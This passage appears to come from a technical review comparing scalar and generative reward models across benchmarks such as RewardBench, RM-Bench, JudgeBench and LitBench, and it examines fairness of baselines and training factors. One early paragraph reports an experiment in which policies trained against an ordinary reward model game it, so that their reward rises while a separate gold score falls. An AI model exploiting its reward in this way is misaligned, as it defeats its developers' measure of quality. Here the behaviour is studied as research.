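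If preference probabilities are a logistic function of the difference between two scores, a model that predicts scores accurately also predicts preferences accurately. The logistic function's slope is never more than 1/4, so an error of 0.4 in the difference changes the predicted probability by at most 0.1. Zhang, Liu and colleagues use this to bound the average preference error by $\tfrac14\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{MSE}}$, where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. Accurate preferences don't guarantee accurate scores, because adding ten to every score leaves all preferences unchanged but makes the squared error large.

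They then argue that, with enough data, training the two heads jointly gives each a lower squared error than training them separately. The proof assumes that the same language-model weights are right for both tasks, so each kind of label helps to find them.

Another theorem concerns the preference head when used alone. If $r_s$ is its score and $r_m$ is the average predicted attribute rating, then under certain assumptions

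$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$$

for constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that a high preference score guarantees a reasonable level of quality on the attributes. How much it guarantees depends on $\varepsilon$. The theorem assumes that the language model's features are bounded, which also bounds both scores, so some large enough $\varepsilon$ would satisfy the inequality for any pair of heads. The experiments have to show whether the link is useful.

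On RewardBench, a 2B model trained on 40,000 comparisons scored 64.2 with the Bradley-Terry loss alone and 71.0 with joint training. Both scores used only the preference head. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in the 20,000 rated responses used in joint training. A 7B joint model also narrowly beat a 70B model trained on the same ratings, 89.0 to 88.8, but the 7B model was also trained on the 40,000 comparisons.

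One experiment tested for reward hacking by training policies against each reward model and tracking a "gold" score from a separate 7B reward model, which stood in for human judgment. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the policy's reward kept rising while the gold score rose slowly and then fell. With the joint model, both scores kept rising, even when the policy was trained on only the preference head's score. The joint model also resisted reward hacking when the policy's prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data.

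Averaging the scores of two separately trained models didn't work as well, which suggests that sharing a language model matters. In Best-of-N selection on unfamiliar prompts, the average did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone because the attribute model was weaker. However, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model built on a 7B base showed no clear hacking on unfamiliar prompts, so hacking isn't universal. The gold score itself comes from a reward model, which may share some of the flaws being tested.

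### Objections and replies

A scalar score comes without reasons. *SHE* (2025), which trains models to judge whether products match shopping searches, reports that this made errors harder to diagnose. The attribute head partly helps by showing, for example, that a response scored well on correctness but badly on verbosity, though it can't identify the faulty sentence. Supporters of scalar models can also argue that training often doesn't need a written reason. In *SHE*'s test, replacing the scalar model with a generative one raised the final classification score only from 77.31 to 77.66.

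*Open Rubric System* objects that one number compresses many preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues accept that a single reward model may not capture conflicting human preferences. But GRPO needs one number per response from any kind of judge, so written criteria only move the compression to a later step, although people can inspect and edit the criteria. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) calculates advantages from the reward model's internal features as well as its score, which keeps more of the information without any text.

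Scalar models may also learn surface features, such as length or formatting, that happen to separate chosen from rejected responses. Liu, Zeng and colleagues saw this in early experiments that mixed pairs with opposite preferences, but they didn't study it closely. They regard it as a data problem, and their curated pairs made the models much less sensitive to style. The larger models in the series were also less sensitive than the smaller ones.

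The objection that a scalar model can't spend extra computation on a difficult case is harder to answer. Developers can average several scalar models instead. In a comparison reported by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, an ensemble of three raised RewardBench accuracy from 68.2 to 71.0 with 400,000 training pairs, but only from 64.2 to 65.2 with 40,000. Developers can also use a larger base model, but this may not help much. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models led at 7B and 8B and then gained little up to 70B, while generative models improved substantially between 7B and 32B.

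Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, found that scalar models did better on the easy cases in RM-Bench and generative models did better on the hard ones. Their judge gives an immediate verdict and writes out its reasoning only when its confidence is low. At 8B parameters, this used 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning about every case, with no loss of average accuracy.

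## Accuracy on reward model benchmarks

On the standard benchmarks, the best scalar and generative reward models now have similar scores, and which kind ranks higher depends on the benchmark and on which models a paper includes. When both kinds learned from the same human annotations, the generative model was usually a few points more accurate, mostly because it did better on mathematics and code.

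### The strongest models

The table below combines the self-reported figures for Skywork-Reward-V2, J1 and the Fast-Slow Thinking model with those from three other papers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both kinds of reward model, trained on a new set of human comparisons. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEP-GRM, a judge that writes a rubric and a verdict on each criterion before its final choice. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that lists the differences between two responses before writing its rubric. The last column shows results on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench in which the model must pick the best of several responses.

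| Model and size | Kind | Training data | Votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1, 70B (2024) | Scalar | Mix of public preference sets | – | 95.1 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 76.5 |
| HelpSteer3 English, 70B | Scalar | 32,000 human comparisons | – | – | 79.9 | 73.7 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3, 8B | Scalar | 26 million curated pairs | – | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 78.2 |
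| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1, 8B | Scalar | 26 million curated pairs | – | 96.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| J1-Llama, 70B | Generative | 22,000 synthetic pairs | 1 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | – |
| HelpSteer3, all subsets, 49B | Generative | 40,000 human comparisons | 32 | – | 84.0 | 78.6 | – |
| Fast-Slow Thinking, always reasoning, 8B | Generative | 20,000 pairs | 1 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | – |
| STEP-GRM, 8B | Generative | 25,000 pairs | 1 | 87.2 | 75.7 | – | – |
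| RIGHTDIFF, 8B | Generative | 55,000 pairs | 1 | 86.1 | 76.1 | – | – |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score in every column. It also led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested it for biases. Among the generative models whose RewardBench 2 scores Liu, Zeng and colleagues list, LMUnit, a 72B model that uses rubrics, has the highest, at 82.1.

RewardBench deserves the least weight of the four benchmarks. The best models score above 95% on it, which leaves little room to improve. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on newer benchmarks.

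The JudgeBench scores aren't all comparable, because research groups average them differently. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on code. Wang, Zeng and colleagues count every pair equally, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues average the four category scores, which gives a coding pair almost four times the weight of a knowledge pair. If every pair counts equally, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 78.6% (275 pairs right), the same as the HelpSteer3 judge with 32 votes.

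The method of averaging can reverse a ranking. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report a score of 86.2 for o3-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI used as a judge at its highest effort setting. Their experimental scalar model, whose training data included pairs with reversed labels, scores 83.4. But the scalar model judges more pairs correctly, 286 compared with 283 for o3-mini.

### Which scalar models the papers compare against

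Several new generative models have a reported lead because they were compared with old models. Chen, Zhao and colleagues report that STEP-GRM averages 81.5 over RewardBench and RM-Bench, the best result in their comparison. The strongest scalar model in it, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B from 2024, averages 80.6. They include none of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. The 8B version built on Qwen3, the same base that STEP-GRM uses, averages 88.2, which is 6.7 points above STEP-GRM, and even the 1.7B version averages 84.5.

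Chen, Huang and colleagues claim that RIGHTDIFF surpasses all open-source reward models, with an average of 81.1. They compare it with four scalar models, the best of which averages 79.1, and leave out the 2024 Gemma model and the V2 series.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison. Their hybrid judge averages 84.3 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 83.2 for the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The lead comes entirely from RM-Bench, where the hybrid scores 87.9 and the scalar model 82.6. The scalar model is slightly ahead on the other two benchmarks. The comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which averages 89.7, so their claim that the judge is state of the art doesn't hold either. Still, their judge was trained on 20,000 examples and came close to a strong scalar model trained on 26 million pairs.

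Generative models led in earlier comparisons. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the models of 2024 on requests from real users. GPT-4o scored highest, at 73.8, and the best scalar model, Starling-RM-34B, scored 71.2. Liu, Zeng and colleagues later reported 74.5 on the same benchmark for a scalar model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and 86.4 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

These RMB scores measure agreement with GPT-4, which rated the responses when Zhou, Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark. In a sample of 200 pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. A reward model that scores 86 therefore agrees with GPT-4 more often than the annotators did. Some of its score may reflect preferences particular to GPT-4, and so may GPT-4o's first place.

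### HelpSteer3-Preference: two kinds of model on the same comparisons

Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected 40,476 comparisons in four subsets: general requests, science and engineering, code, and 13 languages other than English. They followed the procedure of HelpSteer2-Preference. Annotators for science needed a relevant degree, those for code needed work experience, and none were allowed to use language models.

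For the scalar models, they started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and used the Bradley-Terry loss weighted by the strength of the preference. For the generative models they used GRPO. The judge reads both responses, writes an analysis, rates the helpfulness of each response and gives a ranking from 1 (the first is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). Its reward is the total error with a minus sign:

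$$R = -|\hat h_1 - h_1| - |\hat h_2 - h_2| - |\hat p - p|$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the human helpfulness ratings, $p$ is the human ranking, and the hats mark the judge's numbers. If people rated the responses 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, a judge that writes 5, 2 and 1 is off by one on both the first rating and the ranking, so it scores −2. An answer in the wrong format loses another 100 points.

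The first judge started from the same Llama model as the scalar models and did poorly, scoring 72.5 on RM-Bench and 53.4 on JudgeBench, where it did no better than guessing on the reasoning and coding pairs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues concluded that the method needs a model that already reasons before it answers. They switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, a smaller model derived from the same Llama and further trained on reasoning tasks.

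| Starting model, trained on all subsets | Scalar: RM-Bench / JudgeBench | Generative: RM-Bench / JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 / 68.9 | 72.5 / 53.4 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1 | not reported | 82.7 / 75.1 |

With the same starting model, the reward model that writes critiques scored 6.0 points lower than the scalar model on RM-Bench and 15.5 points lower on JudgeBench. It scored higher than the scalar model only when it started from a reasoning model instead, and that change alone added 10.2 and 21.7 points. A scalar model might also have gained from starting with the reasoning model, but that result is missing, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from the critique and how much from the better starting model.

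The comparison between the original scalar models and the reasoning-based judges is still useful as a comparison of two practical methods. These are the scores with a single vote:

| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All HelpSteer3 subsets | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| English subsets | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
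| Multilingual subset | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

The generative model is ahead in seven of the eight comparisons and trails by one pair in the eighth. The result in the bottom row reverses the 2024 result on HelpSteer2-Preference, where judges that imitated human explanations lost to scalar models. The newer judges had both a different training method and a better starting model.

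Voting with 32 rationales added between 1.3 and 1.7 points on RM-Bench and between 3.5 and 4.0 on JudgeBench.

However, the generative model's reward uses the helpfulness ratings as well as the preferences, while the scalar model's Bradley-Terry loss uses only the preferences. The generative model also took 3,264 node-hours to train on all subsets, compared with 30 for the scalar model. Each node had eight H100 GPUs.

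The choice of training data mattered more than the kind of model. The scalar model's RM-Bench score ranged from 73.5 when trained on the code subset alone to 82.4 when trained on the multilingual subset, a difference of 8.9 points. The largest gap between the two kinds of model trained on the same data was 4.4 points. Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute much of the difference between their English and multilingual scalar models to response length. Both models preferred a short correct response to a short incorrect one about 85% of the time. When the incorrect response was longer, the rate fell to 59.8% for the English model and 78.3% for the multilingual model. Annotators of the English subsets had preferred longer responses more strongly than annotators of the multilingual subset.

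*RLBFF* (2025), a later paper, found gaps of a similar size between the scalar and generative versions of a reward model that judges responses by principles the user can choose. The scalar version scores 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench, and the generative version scores 86.2 and 81.4. Other generative models did much worse on JudgeBench than expected from their RM-Bench scores. RewardAnything-8B scored 62.6 on JudgeBench, below every scalar model in the comparison.

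Wu, Zhang and colleagues used the same base model and training examples for both modes of their 8B judge. It scores 80.3 on RM-Bench when it answers immediately and 88.2 when it reasons first. On JudgeBench, the scores are 65.1 and 72.4, respectively. However, the immediate answers come from an answer-only judge, not a scalar head, and the reasoning mode received additional reinforcement learning.

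### Where written reasoning helps

The overall gains in HelpSteer3-Preference hide large differences between domains. This table gives the generative model's accuracy minus the scalar model's on the same training data, again with one vote:

| Domain | All subsets | English | Multilingual | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench: mathematics | +8.7 | +8.2 | +9.5 | +17.1 |
| RM-Bench: code | +8.9 | +5.4 | +7.9 | +10.2 |
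| RM-Bench: chat | +0.1 | −1.8 | −9.0 | −7.7 |
| RM-Bench: safety | −0.8 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| JudgeBench: coding | +4.8 | +19.0 | +14.3 | +26.2 |
| JudgeBench: mathematics | +5.4 | +1.8 | +5.4 | −1.7 |
| JudgeBench: reasoning | +4.1 | −5.1 | +3.1 | +7.1 |
| JudgeBench: knowledge | +8.4 | −3.3 | −1.3 | −3.3 |

Models that write critiques gain nearly all of their advantage in mathematics and code, as expected from the argument for critiques. The two kinds of model are about equal on safety, and the critique-writing model is often much worse on chat. The JudgeBench figures are less precise because the categories are small. Each coding pair changes the score by 2.4 points, though a gain of 26.2 points still means 11 more pairs judged correctly.

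On knowledge questions, the scalar model scored higher than the model that writes out its reasoning in three of the four comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report the same split for much stronger models. Compared with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, o3-mini scores higher on coding (100 to 78.6) and reasoning (89.8 to 75.5), but lower on knowledge (67.5 to 76.6). A likely reason is that reasoning helps a judge check whether a program is correct but can't give it facts it never learned.

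Some of the scalar models' weakness on code comes from their labels. The scalar model trained only on the code subset scored 65.5 on RM-Bench code and 54.8 on JudgeBench coding. The annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but both benchmarks score only correctness. A reward model that learns the annotators' preferences will therefore lose points on these tests, even if programmers would agree with its judgments.

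RewardBench gives a misleading picture of reasoning ability. ArmoRM, an 8B scalar model from 2024, scores 97.3 in the benchmark's Reasoning category, compared with 83.4 for STEP-GRM. On RM-Bench mathematics the order reverses, with ArmoRM at 57.5 and STEP-GRM at 73.4. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that RewardBench's preferred mathematics solutions put the answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A model can therefore tell them apart by format without checking the mathematics.

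Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that generative models did better on RM-Bench's "hard" pairs. A pair is hard when the worse response is longer or has more formatting than the better one, not when the problem takes more steps, so these pairs test whether a model can ignore style. On the same HelpSteer data, the generative model's advantage on hard pairs was −0.7, +1.0, −4.9 and +5.4 points in the order of the table's columns, so written reasoning did not consistently help the model ignore style.

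### What leaderboards can't settle

Models on a leaderboard differ in much more than whether they write a critique. The Skywork-Reward-V2 series shows how much the base model can matter. Its 8B models learned from the same 26 million pairs with the same loss, but the one built on Llama scores 92.8 on RM-Bench and the one built on Qwen3 scores only 82.6. The 3B Llama version and the 4B Qwen3 version are almost level, at 81.1 and 81.6, so Llama isn't consistently better. The 10.2-point gap at 8B is larger than most of the gaps between scalar and generative models that researchers try to explain by the written reasoning.

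Even a single model's score on the same benchmark varies between papers. On RM-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 74.5 in Liu, Zeng and colleagues' table and 61.0 in Wu, Zhang and colleagues', while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scores 64.7 and 72.1 respectively. Wu, Zhang and colleagues may also have copied one score into the wrong column. They list DeepSeek-GRM-27B at 69.0 on JudgeBench, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues' table gives 69.0 as its RMB score and has no JudgeBench score for it.

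Generative models also have settings that scalar models lack, such as the number of votes. Using 32 votes raises the HelpSteer3 judge's JudgeBench score from 75.1 to 78.6, enough to change its place in a ranking, and many papers report only one vote. Generative judges can also lose points by failing to decide, whereas a scalar model always returns a number. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues skipped the supervised stage for their 4B judge, it scored 55.1 on JudgeBench instead of 69.4 because it often gave no definite verdict.

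Finally, a model may have seen the test questions in training. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), RewardBench's maintainers said that about 5,000 of the Skywork training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Preference 700K, another widely used collection, also contained many matching prompts. Retraining the Skywork models without the suspect prompts didn't lower overall accuracy, and it improved accuracy on Safety and Reasoning. Overlap in the data therefore doesn't prove that a score is inflated.

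The risk of contamination affects both kinds of model, since STEP-GRM and RIGHTDIFF also drew on the Skywork preference data. It is harder to rule out for a model trained on 26 million pairs from public sources than for one trained on 20,000. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) considers contamination a concern for both RewardBench and RM-Bench, because language models generated much of the text in such benchmarks. The paper excludes from its own leaderboard any reward model known to have trained on data similar to the leaderboard's test set.

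## Whether the gain comes from the written reasoning or from the output format

A judge that writes a critique before its verdict differs from a scalar reward model in both its written reasoning and its output format. Comparing these two models with a third that writes only a verdict can separate the effects of reasoning and format, if all three are trained on the same data.

Two projects trained all three kinds of model, GenRM (Zhang and colleagues) for mathematics and *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) for creative writing. In both, the answer-only judge was about as good as the scalar model. Written reasoning improved the results in mathematics but made them worse for stories.

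### How GenRM learns to check solutions

GenRM's main test uses GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model from 2023, write 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems. They kept up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem and used them to train Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters as verifiers.

The scalar baseline is a discriminative verifier, or classifier. One version of GenRM gives only an answer, and another, GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought"), writes a rationale first.

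Both versions of GenRM also learn to solve problems themselves. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}}$ is the next-token loss on the verdicts, and on the rationales if there are any, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}}$ is the same loss on correct solutions. The weight $\lambda$ was 1/4 for GSM8K. Learning to write solutions made both versions better at checking them, although too much of this data made them worse. The benefit also went the other way, since models that learned to check solutions got better at writing them.

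GenRM-CoT is trained on example rationales, which Gemini 1.0 Pro also wrote. Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini to check each solution step by step, and they discarded every rationale that ended in the wrong verdict. Many bad rationales can pass this filter, because a model that guesses "Yes" or "No" is right half the time. They therefore also gave Gemini a reference solution that reached the correct answer, which made errors easier to find. Because the automatic answer checker can make mistakes, they used a solution only if more than half of its rationales agreed with the checker.

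The verifier itself never receives a reference solution, in training or in use. Its rationales often include a line headed "Expected Answer", where it derives what a step should have been. GenRM-CoT scores a solution by averaging its probability of "Yes" over 32 rationales.

### The cable subscription problem

One GSM8K problem shows what the rationale can add. Tim cancels a cable package that costs \$60 a month and subscribes to Netflix for \$10. He also subscribes to Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost \$10 each before a 20% discount for bundling them. How much does he save?

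The two bundled services cost \$20 before the discount and \$16 after it. With Netflix, Tim pays \$26, so he saves \$34. The solution under review takes 20% off \$10, as if that were the price of both services together rather than of each. This makes the bundle \$8, the total \$18 and the saving \$42. The rest of the arithmetic is correct.

The classifier gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999, while GenRM-CoT gave it 0.0015. In the rationale that Zhang and colleagues print, GenRM-CoT marks the \$8 as incorrect and calculates the price of the bundle as \$16. The score of 0.0015 is an average over 32 rationales, so the probabilities of "Yes" add up to 0.048, and none of them can be above 5%.

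In two other examples, GenRM-CoT's scores are close to one half. In a MATH problem about the equation of a line, the solution simplifies an expression to $\tfrac{3}{2}x - \tfrac{23}{2}$ when it should get $\tfrac{3}{2}x - 13$. The classifier scored this incorrect solution 0.827, and GenRM-CoT scored it 0.438. For a correct solution to a problem about weight loss, the classifier's score was only 0.040, and GenRM-CoT's was 0.513. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often each verifier is right.

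### How much each change adds

Zhang and colleagues compared the verifiers by Best-of-N on GSM8K, on the harder competition problems in MATH, and on two tasks that involve sorting and combining words. Answer-only GenRM did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, while GenRM-CoT did substantially better than answer-only GenRM. Most of the gain therefore came from the rationales and the voting they make possible, not from answering in text.

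The answer-only version's slight edge over the classifier may come from its training data rather than its output format. It learned from correct solutions as well as verdicts, whereas the classifier learned only from verdicts. Zhang and colleagues count this joint training as an advantage of the text format and argue that a scalar head rules it out. That argument seems too strong, because Critique-out-Loud trains one language model with both a scalar head and a next-token loss, and nothing obvious prevents that loss from covering solutions too.

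The paper's best-known result is that GenRM-CoT raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Gemini 1.0 Pro solves 73% with one attempt per problem and no verifier, and 93.4% when it makes 16 attempts and the 9B GenRM-CoT picks one. Much of the difference comes from having 16 attempts and any competent verifier, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of written reasoning.

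The gap between GenRM-CoT and the classifier is much smaller. Zhang and colleagues measure it by how many solutions GenRM-CoT needs to match the classifier. On GSM8K it needs about 13 instead of 16, or 1.2 times fewer. On MATH, which the verifiers were not trained on, it needs 5 instead of 32, or 6.4 times fewer. When they chose the final answer by a vote weighted by each solution's verifier score, the advantage on MATH fell to 2.5 times fewer solutions.

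They also report exact scores for both verifiers on four mathematics subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The verifiers had trained only on grade-school problems.

| MMLU subject | One attempt, no verifier | Classifier | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
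| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

GenRM-CoT leads the classifier by 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger leads in the harder subjects. The classifier alone provides about 95% of the total improvement over a single attempt in the two easier subjects, and 64% in college mathematics. The last two subjects have only 100 test questions each, so their gaps amount to three or four questions.

### Creative writing

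Nobody can check a short story step by step against a correct answer. Fein and colleagues built LitBench from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. Each pair contains two stories for the same prompt. The preferred story has clearly more upvotes and was posted later, so it didn't win by having more time to collect votes. Preferred stories were longer in 65% of the initial pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

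The three kinds of reward model were trained on 43,827 pairs and tested on 2,480 newer ones. The best Bradley-Terry model agreed with the votes on 78% of pairs, marginally more than the best answer-only judge, whose score also rounds to 78%. The judge that reasoned first reached 72%, slightly less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 73% without any training on the task.

Fein and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgments of how good a story is. This is plausible, because they read 50 of the pairs and found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, which readers respond to without reasoning step by step.

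But the reasoning judge may have scored only 72% because of the rationales it was trained to imitate. GPT-4.1 wrote them, and when prompted to judge the stories itself, it agrees with the votes on only 70% of pairs, less than a small model trained on the votes alone. The reasoning judge may have learned GPT-4.1's preferences along with its reasoning, which would be consistent with their similar scores.

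The reasoning judge also used only one rationale per pair, while GenRM-CoT used 32. Voting would probably not have closed the gap, since 32 votes raised the HelpSteer3 judges' JudgeBench scores by at most 4 points. A larger base model helped the reasoning judge somewhat. Its accuracy rose steadily with size and reached 74% in that comparison, while the answer-only judge was about as accurate with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters as with 7 or 8 billion.

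Upvotes are an imperfect measure of quality, and the models may have learned the habits of one forum's users. To test this, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories and ranked them with the Bradley-Terry model. Crowd workers preferred the top-ranked story to the bottom-ranked one 57% of the time, and preferred the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. So the scores carry over only weakly to new stories.

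### Turning the reasoning off

Some recent language models can answer with or without a long chain of thought, so researchers can vary the reasoning while keeping the weights fixed. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They prompted three small Qwen3 models, without any further training, to judge RewardBench pairs in both orders.

Thinking raised average accuracy over the four categories from 51.9 to 62.0 at 0.6B, from 67.6 to 77.9 at 1.7B and from 79.1 to 89.7 at 4B, a gain of about 10 points at each size. At every size, the gain was between 19 and 21 points on Reasoning and at most 4 on Safety. Accuracy on Chat Hard rose by 2 points at 0.6B, 14 at 1.7B and 19 at 4B, so the smallest model seems to have been too weak to benefit from thinking about subtle cases. Thinking also made the 4B judge less sensitive to the order of the responses.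 Its verdict stayed the same after a swap in 91% of cases, up from 83%.

The 10-point gain is much larger than the 0.8 points by which the 32B Reward Reasoning Model beat its answer-only counterpart on the same benchmark. The main difference is that the answer-only counterpart had been trained to judge and the Qwen3 models had not. A model that has practised thinking before it answers may also do unusually badly when it has to answer without thinking. The 10 points therefore measure what a user gains by leaving thinking on in an untrained judge, and probably overstate what a developer would gain by adding reasoning to a trained one.

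Size matters too, according to Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*. Their benchmark tests judges of image tasks on one criterion at a time, such as factual accuracy or clarity, and compares the verdicts with human ones. This table gives the percentage of correct verdicts without and with thinking:

| Judge | Open-ended tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, 8B | 59.1 → 61.0 | 62.0 → 65.9 |
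| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 54.2 → 60.6 | 56.9 → 70.7 |
| InternVL3.5, 38B | 65.4 → 65.1 | 71.4 → 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 65.5 → 64.9 | 71.4 → 73.9 |

Thinking helped both small judges and made little difference to the large ones. For instance, the 8B InternVL judge became much better at detecting when a response won on one criterion and lost on another. Xiong and colleagues suggest that large models have already learned to apply a criterion, while small ones need to work through it.

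The InternVL rows are the cleaner comparison because both modes use the same weights. The two Qwen3-VL versions were trained differently, which may account for some of the 14-point gain at 8B.

Two features of the benchmark make thinking look less useful than it might be. The prompt asks every judge for a detailed justification before the verdict, so even the judges without thinking write a critique, and the table shows what a long chain of thought adds to a short critique. And on the reasoning tasks, Xiong and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses were right or both were wrong. Written steps should help most with checking final answers, but a judge can't settle these pairs that way.

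### Other explanations for the gain

A judge that writes a rationale also uses more computation, and perhaps any other use of that computation would work as well. Jayarao and colleagues tested several alternatives on the Qwen3 judges with thinking turned off. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in points:

| Change to the plain judge | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the verdicts of three samples | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
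| Add a written rubric | +0.9 | +3.6 | +4.9 |
| Add seven solved examples | +4.4 | +4.2 | +4.5 |
| Add a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.3 | +3.3 | +6.2 |
| Turn thinking on | +10.1 | +10.3 | +10.6 |

Pooling three samples tripled the computation and added less than 2 points. Thinking used 1.3 to 4.3 times as much computation as the plain judge, depending on the model and category, and added about 10 points. So extra computation is not enough if the judge only uses it to repeat the same quick verdict. The exception is Safety, where a rubric did better than thinking for the 1.7B and 4B models, probably because those cases depend on applying a policy correctly.

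Giving the 4B model a reference answer closed more than half of the gap. This suggests that much of a judge's thinking goes into working out what a good answer would be, as GenRM-CoT does in its "Expected Answer" lines. The 0.6B model did not benefit from the reference, so a judge needs some ability of its own to use one.

GenRM-CoT's 32 votes also use computation that isn't available to the classifier. The votes weren't needed to beat the classifier in college mathematics, where a single rationale was enough, but they seem to matter more on GSM8K. In Zhang and colleagues' charts for the 7B verifier, Best-of-16 with one rationale reaches about 89% at most, roughly the same as the answer-only version. With 32 rationales, it reached 91.7%. On easy problems, then, reasoning may help mainly by giving the verifier several judgments to average. On Multi-Crit, however, Xiong and colleagues found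 that voting clearly improved only OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o, with inconsistent results for the other judges.

The quality of the training rationales made a large difference. When Gemini wrote them without a reference solution, the 7B GenRM-CoT solved 87.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 91.7% when Gemini had one. That is no better than giving a verdict without reasoning first, so poor rationales can cancel the benefit of reasoning. Training on several rationales for each solution also helped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this keeps the verifier from learning the errors in any one of them.

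Mathematics and creative writing may have given opposite results because the writer of a rationale can use a reference solution to find the error in a mathematics answer, but has no equivalent for a story. LitBench therefore doesn't establish whether reasoning is unsuited to judging stories or whether GPT-4.1's reasons were just not good enough to learn from.

A stronger teacher could also explain GenRM-CoT's lead over the classifier, since Gemini 1.0 Pro is more capable than the Gemma models that learned from its rationales. The teacher's help seems to lie more in the reference solutions and the filtering than in its general ability. When Zhang and colleagues prompted Gemini to judge the same GSM8K solutions, also with 32 rationales, even the 2B GenRM-CoT beat it. In the word exercises, a simple program wrote the rationales instead of a teacher model, and GenRM-CoT still selected solutions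 almost as well as a perfect verifier would have, on longer lists than it had trained on. RM-R1 also reports that exposure to a stronger model's rationales did little for a judge that then answered without writing one.

The remaining explanation is the training objective. GenRM-CoT and the LitBench judge both learned by imitation. A rationale has many tokens and the verdict has one, so most of the loss measures how closely the model copies the teacher's wording, and only a small part measures whether the verdict is right. GenRM-CoT's results show that imitation can work when the rationales are good, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary for a gain. It does seem to help, though, because RM-R1 scored higher than the judge that wrote rationales with only supervised training.

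Reinforcement learning on other tasks does not replace training on judging. Xiong and colleagues tested three models that other groups had trained with GRPO to solve mathematics and chart problems. The models had become better at solving such problems but were worse than their shared base model at recognising when two criteria favoured different responses.

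## Training data needed and performance on unfamiliar inputs

Supporters of generative reward models often call them more sample-efficient than scalar ones. The phrase covers three separate claims:

- They need fewer preference labels to reach a given accuracy.
- They need fewer candidate solutions in Best-of-N to find a correct one.
- They lose less accuracy on kinds of input that their training data did not include.

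A model can be efficient in one of these ways but not the others. On MATH, GenRM-CoT needed far fewer candidate solutions than the classifier but not fewer labels, because both verifiers learned from the same labelled solutions. GenRM-CoT also needed rationales for training.

To test the claim about labels, researchers need a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data. To test the claim about unfamiliar inputs, they need a benchmark from a different source than the training data.

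### A judge trained on its own rationales

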